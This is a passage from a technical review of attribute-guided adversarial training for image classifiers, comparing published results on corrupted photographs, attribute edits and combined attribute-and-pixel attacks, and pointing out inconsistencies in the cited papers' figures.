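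One plausible reason is that AGAT's attributes for digits are matrix entries. Changing one entry can shift a digit, but a clean rotation requires changing four entries together in the right proportions. A search that mainly pushes the entries away from their starting values will therefore produce shifts and slants much more readily than rotations.

### Corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, at five levels of severity. Gokhale and colleagues used the highest. They trained AGAT with blur alone, noise alone and both. They compared it with methods including adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits for an image and a PGD-attacked copy of it, and test-time training, which updates the classifier on each test image before classifying that image.

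| Training | Unaltered (%) | Weather (%) | Blur (%) | Noise (%) | Digital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 71.6 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 83.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 68.5 |
| Test-time training | 92.1 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| AGAT, blur only | 91.3 | 78.4 | 75.1 | 49.3 | 75.4 |
| AGAT, noise only | 90.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 62.4 | 73.1 |
| AGAT, both | 89.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 65.8 | 71.6 |

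The published averages are 66.4% for the plain classifier and 72.3% for AGAT with both edits. The 66.4% looks like an error, because the plain classifier's 15 separate accuracies average 65.4%. The gain would then be about 7 points instead of 6. The published 70.5% for test-time training appears to include unaltered photographs. Without them, the average is 69.0%, so AGAT's lead over test-time training is also slightly larger than the paper reports.

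AGAT's largest gains are on noise, with accuracy on Gaussian noise rising from 44.9% to 67.7%. Adversarial logit pairing did better on noise overall (75.4% to AGAT's 65.8%), but it scored only 35.2% on fog and 26.4% on contrast, where AGAT reached 79.0% and 81.5%.

AGAT also helped with some corruptions that resemble neither of its edits. Accuracy on frost, for example, rose from 63.3% to 79.2%. Gokhale and colleagues report consistent improvements over the plain classifier on all 15 corruptions, but in their own figures the version with both edits did worse on pixelation (48.6% against 54.9%) and slightly worse on JPEG compression, elastic distortion and brightness.

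An accuracy of 72% was a good result in 2020 and is well below what newer systems reach. Most of the recent progress comes from test-time adaptation, in which the classifier adjusts itself to unlabelled test images as they arrive:

- Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, started from a standard network with 56.49% accuracy at the highest severity. Recomputing its normalisation statistics from each batch of test images raised this to 79.56%. Also adjusting a few parameters to make the predictions more confident raised it to 81.42%.
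- *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a mean error of 13.9%, or 86.1% accuracy, when the corruptions follow one another in a continuous stream.
- Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, adapted CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions. They reached 79.8% with a medium-sized version and 88.7% with the largest models they tried.

*AR2* (2025) reports a mean corruption error of 30.4% for a method that repairs an already trained network. Mean corruption error is a different measure from accuracy at the highest severity.

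AGAT used no test images in training, so these numbers aren't evidence that its training method is worse. The starting networks also differ. The plain classifiers of Gokhale and colleagues and of Guha Majumdar and Saha differ by 9 points, more than AGAT's whole gain. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) also warns that scores on such benchmarks reflect a controlled shift under a fixed protocol, not general ability to adapt.

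### Nobody attacked the trained classifiers

The main limitation of AGAT's evidence is that the test edits don't depend on the classifier. The tests place blocks in held-out positions, transform digits at random and apply preset corruptions to photographs. An attacker would instead try many edits of each image and keep one that caused an error.

Accuracy can be much lower under the worst edit than under a random one. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on random rotations and shifts, and it got 90.92% of images right after one random edit. When they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the image as correct only if the classifier got every version right, accuracy was 58.90%. The plain classifier scored 60.93% and 2.80% on the same two tests. Accuracy under the worst permitted edit can't exceed average accuracy under random ones, so AGAT,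 which scored 41.43% on the combined digit test, would score at most that, apart from sampling error, against an attacker with the same limits.

When they introduce the min-max problem, Gokhale and colleagues also say they will show that its solutions do better than pixel-level techniques even on imperceptible ℓp-bounded perturbations, which include changes within the ℓ∞ ball. The paper contains no such test. Its four appendices cover how the block pictures were made, sample edits, network architectures and the separate CIFAR-10-C results. The closest result is on the random noise in CIFAR-10-C, where adversarial logit pairing, a defence designed for pixel attacks, beat AGAT by almost 10 points.

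### Searching for hard edits or drawing them at random

Gokhale and colleagues didn't compare AGAT's search with random edits, but other researchers have made that comparison for other searches. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) treats random augmentation and search as versions of one method, in which the developer draws k random edits of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Setting k = 1 gives ordinary random augmentation, and a larger k gives a more thorough search.

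Engstrom and colleagues compared k = 1 with k = 10 for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image. The last column gives accuracy when the tester tries all 775 combinations of rotation and shift. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Images | Training edits | Unaltered (%) | One random edit (%) | Worst of 775 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.31 | 94.23 | 26.02 |
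| | random | 99.53 | 99.35 | 95.79 |
| | worst of ten | 99.48 | 99.37 | 97.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| | random | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 |
| | worst of ten | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet | standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| | random | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
| | worst of ten | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

Under one random edit, the search added almost nothing on MNIST, 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on ImageNet. Under the worst edit, it added 1.5 points on MNIST, 10.3 on CIFAR-10 and 19.9 on ImageNet. A benchmark of random edits, such as AGAT's digits, therefore misses most of the search's possible gain. Random augmentation also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 10 points. Worst-of-ten training did not lower it, but increased training time about sixfold.

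Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations and shifts at random because gradient search worked badly for them. On the plain CIFAR-10 classifier, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy to 62.69%, while the worst of ten random edits reduced it to 20.13%. The loss has many low peaks as angle and shift vary, and a gradient search tends to stop at one of them.

A gradient search can work better with a learned editor. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used StyleGAN for a method they call AdvMix. They find the internal StyleGAN code that best reproduces a photograph. Part of the code controls coarse features such as pose, and the rest controls fine ones, mainly the colouring. They assume the fine part has no effect on the label, so AdvMix replaces it with a random one, then adjusts the replacement by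 gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss. It does this from up to five random starts and trains on the result. Their control, RandMix, inserts a random fine part without searching.

They trained classifiers for four facial attributes in CelebA but named only smiling, because they considered the others sensitive. They tested each classifier on the ordinary test photographs and then against the AdvMix search itself, with ten starts per photograph.

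| Attribute | Test photographs | Plain (%) | RandMix (%) | AdvMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | unaltered | 96.49 | 96.70 | 97.56 |
| | after search | 40.35 | 39.41 | 84.29 |
| Smiling | unaltered | 90.22 | 90.36 | 92.29 |
| | after search | 18.60 | 23.51 | 74.55 |
| Third | unaltered | 83.52 | 84.49 | 85.65 |
| | after search | 3.31 | 3.19 | 69.55 |
| Fourth | unaltered | 78.05 | 76.41 | 79.47 |
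| | after search | 0.23 | 0.42 | 47.95 |

On unaltered photographs, AdvMix cut the smile detector's error from 9.78% to 7.71%, a reduction of 21%, while RandMix cut it by about 1%. The difference was much greater against the search, where random edits gave almost no protection. This second test favours AdvMix, which trained against a shorter run of the same search, so a different search might find more errors.

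*Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021; also known as *Robust Training Using Natural Transformation*) describes a similar method called NaTra. An encoder turns each photograph into a code for an image generator, and a statistical analysis of many codes finds directions that each change one feature, such as the angle of the head. NaTra moves each photograph's code along these directions until the classifier makes a mistake or the change reaches a limit, then adds the resulting image to the training data. The control adds random noise to the codes instead.

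| Task | Plain (%) | Random edits (%) | NaTra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 96.82 | 97.12 | 98.11 |
| Gender | 90.32 | 91.56 | 93.10 |
| Smiling | 84.16 | 86.12 | 86.33 |
| Age | 79.76 | 81.79 | 80.18 |
| Identity | 75.87 | 76.16 | 77.02 |
| Cats | 92.36 | 93.25 | 94.15 |
| Cars | 90.10 | 90.69 | 92.86 |

NaTra was 0.2 to 2.2 points more accurate than random edits on six of the seven tasks, and 1.6 points less accurate on age. All of these figures are for unaltered test images, so they show a slight gain in ordinary accuracy but don't measure robustness to attribute edits.

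Some of the details are also questionable. Wang and colleagues claim an improvement of about 8% over pixel-based adversarial training, but the largest difference in their tables is 2.3 points. They list AdvMix among their baselines, but no row is labelled AdvMix. Four of the five figures in the row for a reduced version of NaTra are identical to AdvMix's published CelebA results, in the same order, so that row is probably mislabelled. The experiment adds little to what Gowal and colleagues had already found.

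### When the edits break a false clue

Attribute edits can help a classifier in two ways. They can fill a gap in the training data, as with AGAT's blocks and digits. The colour of a block is random, so its position doesn't predict the label, and the plain classifier failed because its training data had no blocks in the southern half. They can also break a spurious correlation, which is a link between a nuisance attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in general.

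Gowal and colleagues tested the second case with coloured MNIST digits. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training data, so a classifier could do well there by using colour alone, but the colours in the test data were random. RandMix and AdvMix recolour digits without changing their labels, so colour no longer predicts the digit. Both did better than plain training and pixel-based adversarial training. Their lead shrank as Gowal and colleagues weakened the correlation between colour and digit in the training data, which is good evidence that the gain came from breaking that correlation.

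Breaking it didn't always require a search. In a simpler version with only red, green and blue digits and a linear classifier, Gowal and colleagues varied how often StyleGAN saw red digits during its own training:

| StyleGAN's training digits | RandMix (%) | AdvMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colours balanced | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

With balanced colours, random edits (RandMix) did 3.5 points better than adversarial ones (AdvMix), which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. With 99.9% red digits, RandMix failed badly because a random edit almost never produces the green or blue digit that would correct the classifier, while AdvMix did about as well as before. AdvMix's gradient steps must have found the rare colours, because its five random starts would all be red for about 199 digits in 200 if StyleGAN reproduced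 the colours at the rate in its training data.

The evidence for faces is less direct. Gowal and colleagues noticed that brighter skin and rosier cheeks pushed the plain detector towards "smiling", and they suggest that people smile more often in flash photographs. That correlation would be spurious, but if it held equally in the test photographs, ignoring it would remove a useful clue and should lower test accuracy. AdvMix raised test accuracy instead, so they infer that CelebA's training and test photographs differ slightly in style, though they don't measure the difference. Comparing the detector's errors on flash and non-flash photographs would be a more direct check.

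## What happens when the attacker changes pixels as well?

AGAT gives very little protection against an attacker who can also add pixel noise. Gokhale and colleagues didn't test this, but Gao, Zhao and colleagues did in *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack*. On three of their four datasets, AGAT classifiers were at least 86% accurate under an attribute attack and about 4% accurate or less under the most damaging attack that included noise. On the fourth, a set of faces, accuracy fell to 34%.

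### The joint attack step by step

Gao and colleagues combine an attribute editor with a noise generator, a neural network that produces pixel noise for a given image. The generator learns its own rule for computing noise, whereas PGD applies a fixed rule to the gradient. The generator's inputs are the edited image, the correct label, the gradient of the loss and the noise added so far. It also takes a list of numbers $z$, which the attacker can vary to get different noise for the same image.

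The attacker begins by training the generator against the target classifier for 100,000 steps. This training rewards noise that raises the classifier's loss, and it also rewards variety, measured by

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\tilde{x}^{t}(z_1) - \tilde{x}^{t}(z_2)\right\|_1}{\|z_1 - z_2\|_1}$$

where $\tilde{x}^{t}(z)$ is the noisy image after $t$ of the $T$ noise steps. A generator that ignored $z$ would score zero, and searching over $z$ would then achieve nothing.

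The attack on a single image runs as follows:

1. Choose starting values for the attribute $a$ and for $z$.
2. Edit the image with $a$.
3. Add noise from the generator in $T$ steps of size ε/4, clipping the result so that no pixel differs from the edited image by more than ε.
4. Compute the classifier's loss on the noisy image and send the gradient back through the classifier, the generator and the editor.
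5. Move $a$ and $z$ together in the direction that raises the loss, then return to step 2.
6. After ten rounds, repeat steps 2 and 3 with the final values to produce the attack image.

(In the pseudocode, each noise step starts again from the noise-free edited image, which would keep the noise well below ε if the generator's outputs lie between −1 and 1. An earlier formula in the same paper starts from the latest noisy image, which is presumably what the program does.)

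The limit ε applies to the distance from the edited image, not from the original. An attribute attacker can reach any edited version of the image, and the joint attacker can also reach any image within ε of an edited version.

A spatial transformer edits rotation and scale. A small network estimates the image's current angle or size, and the transformer undoes it, then applies the value the attacker chose. For smiles, Gao and colleagues use matrix subspace projection, a learned editor that finds the part of a face's internal code that represents the attribute and replaces only that part.

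### AGAT under attack

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small image classifier, on four datasets, with one attribute for each:

- **MNIST:** the attacker scales the digits by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, with ε = 0.1.
- **FashionMNIST:** small grey pictures of clothes in ten classes. The attacker rotates them by up to 45 degrees, with ε = 0.1.
- **CelebA:** the classifier predicts gender, and the attacker edits the smile, with ε = 0.01.
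- **SICAPv2:** images of prostate tissue, which the classifier labels as cancerous or not. The attacker rotates them by up to 45 degrees, with ε = 0.01.

The noise limits are strict. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.01 is about 2.5/255, a third of the common 8/255. The attacks are white-box, and the attribute attack in the table is by Joshi and colleagues. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of seven attacks: the four shown, the noise generator without any edit, and the generator and CW each applied after a random edit.

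| Data and attribute | Training | Unaltered (%) | Attribute attack (%) | CW (%) | PGD (%) | Joint attack (%) | Worst of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, scaling | Plain | 96.84 | 82.36 | 12.26 | 9.83 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| | AGAT | 96.72 | 95.84 | 13.28 | 12.40 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| FashionMNIST, rotation | Plain | 93.37 | 74.96 | 6.48 | 6.17 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| | AGAT | 91.53 | 86.59 | 8.69 | 7.94 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
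| CelebA, smile | Plain | 95.65 | 88.30 | 13.75 | 10.35 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| | AGAT | 94.00 | 94.20 | 37.40 | 35.77 | 34.15 | 34.15 |
| SICAPv2, rotation | Plain | 89.71 | 80.70 | 0.14 | 1.42 | 2.17 | 0.14 |
| | AGAT | 76.24 | 87.91 | 4.30 | 8.41 | 5.31 | 4.02 |

On MNIST, AGAT recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the attribute attack, raising it from 82.36% to 95.84%. Under PGD, it raised accuracy by less than 3 points, and the classifier still misclassified seven in eight digits. The pattern was the same on FashionMNIST. The attacker doesn't need to edit the attribute in these cases, since ordinary CW or PGD noise is enough to defeat the classifier.

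On SICAPv2, AGAT also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.71% to 76.24%. Yet the same classifier scored 87.91% under the attribute attack, nearly 12 points higher than with no attack. An attacker who can rotate an image by up to 45 degrees can also leave it unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images. If the 76.24% is right, it is the most AGAT could score under the worst rotation, which is below the plain classifier's 80.70%, and the apparent benefit disappears. One possible explanation is that the editor straightens each image before rotating it, so the edited training images went through processing that the unaltered test images did not. The 76.24% could also be a misprint.

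### How much of the damage comes from the noise

Gao and colleagues used FashionMNIST to test the two parts of the attack separately, switching off one at a time. They chose this dataset because the spatial transformer rotates its images exactly, adding no unintended noise. They tested the plain and AGAT classifiers, plus one trained on CW noise and one trained on the joint attack.

| What the attacker may use | Plain (%) | AGAT (%) | CW-trained (%) | Jointly trained (%) |
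|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.37 | 91.53 | 92.41 | 92.51 |
| Rotation only | 74.51 | 85.41 | 75.44 | 88.49 |
| Noise only | 7.37 | 12.98 | 51.90 | 84.28 |
| Rotation and noise | 0.93 | 1.89 | 50.92 | 79.96 |

Rotation alone cost the AGAT classifier 6 points, a third of what it cost the plain one. Noise alone cost it 79 points.

Rotation still helps an attacker who can already add noise. The AGAT classifier got 12.98% of images right under noise alone and 1.89% under noise and rotation together, so adding rotation made it misclassify about 85% of the images it had still got right, compared with 87% for the plain classifier. AGAT's rotation training therefore helped against rotation on clean images but did almost nothing once the images were noisy. Some of the extra errors may come from the additional attempts, because each new angle also gives the noise generator another image to perturb.

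The attack works even without a careful search. When Gao and colleagues gave each image a random rotation and a random $z$, and let the generator add its noise, the AGAT classifier labelled only 8.63% of images correctly. Optimising the rotation lowered this to 3.11%, and optimising both variables lowered it to 1.89%. Optimising $z$ alone left accuracy at 10.45%, slightly higher than with random values, so it contributed little by itself.

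### The exception on faces

On CelebA, AGAT raised accuracy under CW and PGD by about 25 points. This gain is much larger than on the other datasets, but accuracy was still lower than guessing would achieve on a two-class task. The small ε can't fully explain the larger gain, because accuracy on SICAPv2 rose by only 4 points under CW and 7 under PGD at the same ε. However, SICAPv2 images have four times as many pixels as CelebA images, so an attacker can change more pixels at the same ε.

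The learned editor is a likely cause, though this inference is untested. The other three datasets use exact transformations, whereas the smile editor leaves small reconstruction errors all over the face, so a classifier trained on these faces is, in effect, also trained on slight noise. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024), which trains one network to both classify and denoise images, describes adversarial robustness as deeply related to the addition of noise.

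*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that edits from a generative model can carry hidden noise. It studied DiffPrivate, an attack that edits faces with a diffusion model to fool face recognition. Simple filters such as JPEG compression, which remove fine noise but leave visible edits in place, raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 31.5 points, but by at most 6 points against an attack that searches only within StyleGAN's internal code. Shapira and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on DiffPrivate's edits may learn to resist pixel noise instead of the visible changes. The parallel with AGAT is imperfect because DiffPrivate's search can shape its noise to fool the classifier, while the errors made by AGAT's smile editor are probably not shaped that way.

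Gao and colleagues could test the explanation by passing the training faces through the editor with the smile unchanged, training a classifier on these reconstructions, and attacking it with PGD. If accuracy came out near AGAT's 36%, the editor's artefacts would be responsible for the gain, but if it stayed near the plain classifier's 10%, the smile edits would be responsible.

### A joint attack with the noise added first

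*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, combines attribute edits and noise in the opposite order. The attack changes the photograph's pixels and its attribute values at the same time, then runs both through AttGAN, written $G$ here:

$$a_i = \Pi\left(a_{i-1} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_a L(G(x_{i-1}, a_{i-1}))\right)$$

$$x_i = \Pi\left(x_{i-1} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(G(x_{i-1}, a_{i-1}))\right)$$

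$L$ is the classifier's loss on the edited image, η is the step size, and Π clips each quantity to its permitted range. After 200 rounds, the attacker submits $G(x_{200}, a_{200})$. With the published step size of 0.25/255, each attribute can move by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attacker can change all 15 attributes.

Luo and colleagues measured how often each part of the attack fooled four CelebA classifiers, with ε = 1.5/255:

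| What the attacker changes | Eyeglasses (%) | Goatee (%) | Age (%) | Sideburns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reconstruction only) | 0.02 | 3.49 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| Pixels | 1.83 | 13.58 | 6.10 | 12.51 |
| Attributes | 32.67 | 83.59 | 90.90 | 67.97 |
| Both | 68.20 | 90.51 | 90.38 | 87.08 |

Here the attribute changes fool the classifier more than the pixel changes do, whereas Gao and colleagues found the reverse. The order in which the two changes are made probably explains much of the difference. Ordinary PGD with the same ε fooled the eyeglasses classifier on 49.85% of photographs, but pixel changes that had to pass through AttGAN fooled it on only 1.83%. AttGAN evidently removes most of the noise when it rebuilds the face. Gao and colleagues add the noise last, so nothing removes it.

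The order also affects how to interpret the claim that this attack beats PGD at the same ε. Its success rate against the eyeglasses classifier was 68.20%, compared with PGD's 49.85%, though its advantage nearly disappeared at ε = 4/255. But ε limits only the changes to AttGAN's input. The final image can differ from the original by much more than ε, so this attack can change the image more than PGD can.

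In the experiment most relevant to attribute-based training, Luo and colleagues then trained the eyeglasses classifier for one more pass on 30,000 attacked photographs. They made three versions of the classifier, using PGD for one, the attribute-only attack by Joshi and colleagues for another, and their own joint attack for the third. The table gives each version's accuracy on 10,000 test photographs.

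| Test | Plain (%) | PGD-trained (%) | Attribute-trained (%) | Jointly trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.63 | 99.54 | 99.51 | 99.52 |
| FGSM, ε = 1.5/255 | 73.97 | 86.55 | 77.76 | 94.01 |
| PGD, ε = 1.5/255 | 50.63 | 81.98 | 16.52 | 86.90 |
| Joint attack, ε = 1.5/255 | 12.59 | 27.90 | 74.01 | 67.07 |
| FGSM, ε = 4/255 | 22.47 | 22.09 | 41.78 | 45.51 |
| Joint attack, ε = 4/255 | 4.56 | 10.85 | 10.55 | 12.57 |

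Attribute training lowered the classifier's accuracy under PGD from 50.63% to 16.52%. Unlike AGAT, this training used an attack designed to make the classifier err, so AGAT's unusual update rule can't be the only reason for the failure against pixel noise. The FGSM results look better for attribute training, but they matter much less than the failure under PGD.

The result also counts against a simple version of the artefact explanation for CelebA. AttGAN is a learned editor too, and training on its output didn't protect against PGD. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the editor, image size (224 pixels square here, 32 for Gao and colleagues) and length of training. So artefacts protect against noise only under some conditions, if at all.

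Against this joint attack at the lower ε, attribute training reached 74.01% accuracy, compared with 67.07% for joint training. This may be because AttGAN removes most of the noise and leaves mainly an attribute attack. At ε = 4/255, all of the defended classifiers fell below 13% accuracy.

An inconsistency makes these figures less certain. The attack succeeded 68.20% of the time against the plain eyeglasses classifier, which implies an accuracy of about 32%, but the training experiment gives 12.59%. The two tests used different photographs, but that may not explain the gap, because PGD's results on them differ by less than a percentage point.

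### Training against both changes

Gao and colleagues also used their attack to train the classifier. For each batch of images, they made one version with the full joint attack and another with a random attribute edit and generated noise. They updated the generator to raise the classifier's loss on both versions, and updated the classifier to lower its loss on both versions and the unaltered images. Unlike in AGAT, the attack on each batch was therefore aimed at the current classifier.

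They compared this joint training with plain PGD training and with a simple mixture, in which each training image gets a random attribute edit and then PGD noise. The last column again shows the lowest accuracy under any of the seven attacks.

| Data | Training | Unaltered (%) | Attribute attack (%) | CW (%) | PGD (%) | Joint attack (%) | Worst of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 98.91 | 84.06 | 75.21 | 78.42 | 67.44 | 67.44 |
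| | PGD and random edits | 98.60 | 94.31 | 75.81 | 78.72 | 78.44 | 75.28 |
| | Joint | 96.61 | 95.75 | 91.94 | 87.89 | 85.72 | 85.72 |
| FashionMNIST | PGD | 92.57 | 76.42 | 73.65 | 70.44 | 53.71 | 53.71 |
| | PGD and random edits | 92.17 | 85.82 | 79.12 | 73.80 | 69.82 | 69.82 |
| | Joint | 92.51 | 88.45 | 83.13 | 80.47 | 79.96 | 79.96 |
| CelebA | PGD | 94.79 | 90.68 | 64.31 | 90.47 | 50.41 | 50.41 |
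| | PGD and random edits | 94.01 | 92.68 | 64.58 | 88.06 | 55.41 | 55.27 |
| | Joint | 94.30 | 94.05 | 91.25 | 89.73 | 89.10 | 89.10 |
| SICAPv2 | PGD | 88.90 | 78.90 | 67.31 | 33.47 | 37.32 | 30.30 |
| | PGD and random edits | 89.41 | 87.41 | 65.25 | 55.06 | 40.71 | 40.71 |
| | Joint | 89.20 | 88.37 | 62.07 | 85.33 | 62.95 | 61.83 |

Joint training had the highest worst-case accuracy on every dataset, 10 to 34 points above the simple mixture. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.4 points compared with the plain classifier.

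The simple mixture picks its edits at random, yet its accuracy under the attribute attack is within 1.6 points of AGAT's on all four datasets, and it is far more robust to noise. This is the closest substitute for the missing comparison between AGAT and random edits. The mixture also trains on PGD noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AGAT's search, but it gives no sign that the search helps much.

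The protection from joint training fades quickly when the noise exceeds the level used in training. On CelebA, Gao and colleagues trained with ε = 0.01 and then raised the attacker's limit. Accuracy under the joint attack was 61.22% at ε = 0.02 and 45.30% at ε = 0.03. Even the best of these classifiers therefore does worse than a coin toss at a noise limit slightly below the common 8/255.

Shapira and colleagues tested a newer kind of joint training on face recognition, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They trained one network on clean faces and faces edited through StyleGAN, and another on both kinds plus edited faces with PGD noise. The table gives the share of 216 same-person pairs that each network still matched when the attacks were at their strongest.

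| Training | StyleGAN attack (%) | DiffPrivate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| Edited faces | 51.9 | 38.0 |
| Edited faces, some with PGD noise | 50.7 | 47.2 |

Adding noise to the training made almost no difference against the StyleGAN attack, but it improved the result by 9 points, or about 20 pairs, against DiffPrivate, which seems to carry hidden noise. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that resistance to noise came mainly from training on noise. The experiment didn't include a pure pixel attack, so it can't show how the network trained only on edits would have done against one.

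### How reliable the numbers are

A weak attack that stays within its allowed limits can make a defence look stronger than it is, but not weaker. Better attacks therefore wouldn't raise AGAT's 2% accuracy on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but they might lower the 62% to 89% reported for joint training.

Gao and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks that need no tuning. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) credits AutoAttack with uncovering weaknesses in many published defences. Gao and colleagues also don't say how many steps their PGD and CW attacks took. Published defences have failed under closer testing before. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) re-tested a method that gives some training images more weight than others, and found it gave a "false sense of security"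 and was more vulnerable than ordinary adversarial training.

Some of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that their PGD attack missed errors. On CelebA, the PGD-trained classifier scored 90.47% under PGD but only 55.41% under noise from the generator, with the same ε and no attribute edit. On SICAPv2, the jointly trained classifier scored 85.33% under PGD and 62.07% under CW. Given such large gaps between attacks, another pixel attack might find still more errors.

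The jointly trained classifier learned from the same kind of noise generator that the joint attack uses in the test. It could have learned to resist the noise that generator produces instead of noise in general, much as the PGD-trained classifier on CelebA seems to have learned to resist PGD. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk by training the generator further against each finished classifier. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA, the jointly trained classifier also scored at least 80% under CW and PGD, which use no generator.

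The AGAT classifiers may not match the original AGAT. Gokhale and colleagues published no training code, so Gao and colleagues probably had to write their own version, and they don't report its settings. Gao and colleagues' training in general may not have been well tuned either. Their plain MNIST classifier is right on 96.84% of unaltered digits, while the one trained by Engstrom and colleagues reached 99.31%. A better version of AGAT might have scored somewhat higher against noise, but it would have to close a gap of 80 points or more on three datasets.

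The paper also contains several inconsistencies:

- **Declines on CelebA.** The text reports that 50 rounds of the joint attack lowered accuracy by 56.6% for the plain classifier, 26.1% for AGAT and 7.2% for joint training, relative to the starting accuracy. The figures in the main results table imply declines of 91.9%, 63.7% and 5.5%. If the text is right, AGAT would still be at about 69% after the attack, not 34%.
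- **Repeated values on SICAPv2.** A separate table shows how the attack on a PGD-trained classifier improves with more attributes. Five of its values (22.07%, 26.29%, 30.30%, 57.41% and 62.77%) also appear in the main table, for different attacks or classifiers. A small test set would make some repeats likely, but five is a lot.
- **Conflicting values on SICAPv2.** Random rotation with generated noise scored 38.30% in one table and 30.30% in the other, in what appears to be the same test. A single mistyped digit would explain this.
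- **Worst cases.** The published worst-case column is wrong for five of the 28 classifiers. In four of them, it ignores a lower result under PGD. The AGAT and plain rows are correct.

These errors affect some conclusions more than others. The CelebA exception depends on a row that the paper's text contradicts, so it may not be real. The SICAPv2 figures are the least trustworthy. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, AGAT failed under all six attacks that used noise, with accuracy never above 15%, and no single misprint could change that. The evidence of PGD's effect on the attribute-trained eyeglasses classifier is separate and comes from another group.

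Other researchers seem to have done little to check the work. The paper by Gao and colleagues appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in June 2023 and has two citations in its publication record. Luo and colleagues remark that AGAT isn't robust to small pixel changes, but they didn't test this, and no later test of AGAT against pixel attacks is known. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also uses the name AGAT, but for an unrelated method of deciding which training images should receive PGD noise.

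## Why does robustness to attributes not carry over to pixels?

Attribute training makes a classifier less sensitive to a few kinds of change, such as rotation or a smile, but does not limit its sensitivity to the many other possible changes to an image. A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how this training can affect resistance to pixel noise.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier adds up 102 features of a picture and answers "yes" if the total is above zero:

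$$\text{score} = 1 \cdot s + 2 \cdot a + 0.1 \cdot (p_1 + \dots + p_{100})$$

Here $s$ is a strong, genuine sign of the class, $a$ is a nuisance attribute that happened to correlate with the class in the training data, and the $p_i$ are weak pixel features. For a picture with $s = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and every $p_i = 0.1$, each of the three parts contributes 1, so the score is 3.

An attribute attacker who lowers $a$ by 2 reduces the score from 3 to −1 and flips the label. A pixel attacker can shift all 102 features by up to ε, since $s$ and $a$ also come from the pixels. Lowering every feature by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 1 + 2 + 10 = 13. The label flips at ε = 3/13, or about 0.231.

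Suppose attribute training sets the weight on $a$ to zero. Attribute edits then have no effect, but the score also loses the point that $a$ contributed, while the sum of the weights falls only from 13 to 11. The label now flips at 2/11, or 0.182, so the classifier is easier to fool with pixels than it was before training.

Further training would probably make the classifier more confident again, by raising the weights that remain. The result depends on which ones it raises:

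| Classifier | Weight on $s$ | Weight on $a$ | Weight on each $p_i$ | Score | Pixel change that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 3/13 = 0.231 |
| Attribute removed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 2/11 = 0.182 |
| Removed, more weight on $s$ | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 4/13 = 0.308 |
| Removed, more weight on pixels | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 4 | 4/31 = 0.129 |

The last two classifiers have the same score on this picture and the same immunity to $a$, so attribute training doesn't favor either, even though one tolerates more than twice as much pixel change as the other. Which one training produces depends on the data and the algorithm. Plain gradient descent, for example, raises each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. On this picture it would bring the score back to 4 by doubling all the remaining weights, and the label would still flip at a pixel change of 4/22,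 or 0.182.

In experiments, attribute training has both raised and lowered resistance to pixel noise. AGAT slightly improved resistance to PGD on MNIST, but attribute training cut the eyeglasses classifier's accuracy under PGD from 51% to 17%.

### A bound for attacks in a few directions

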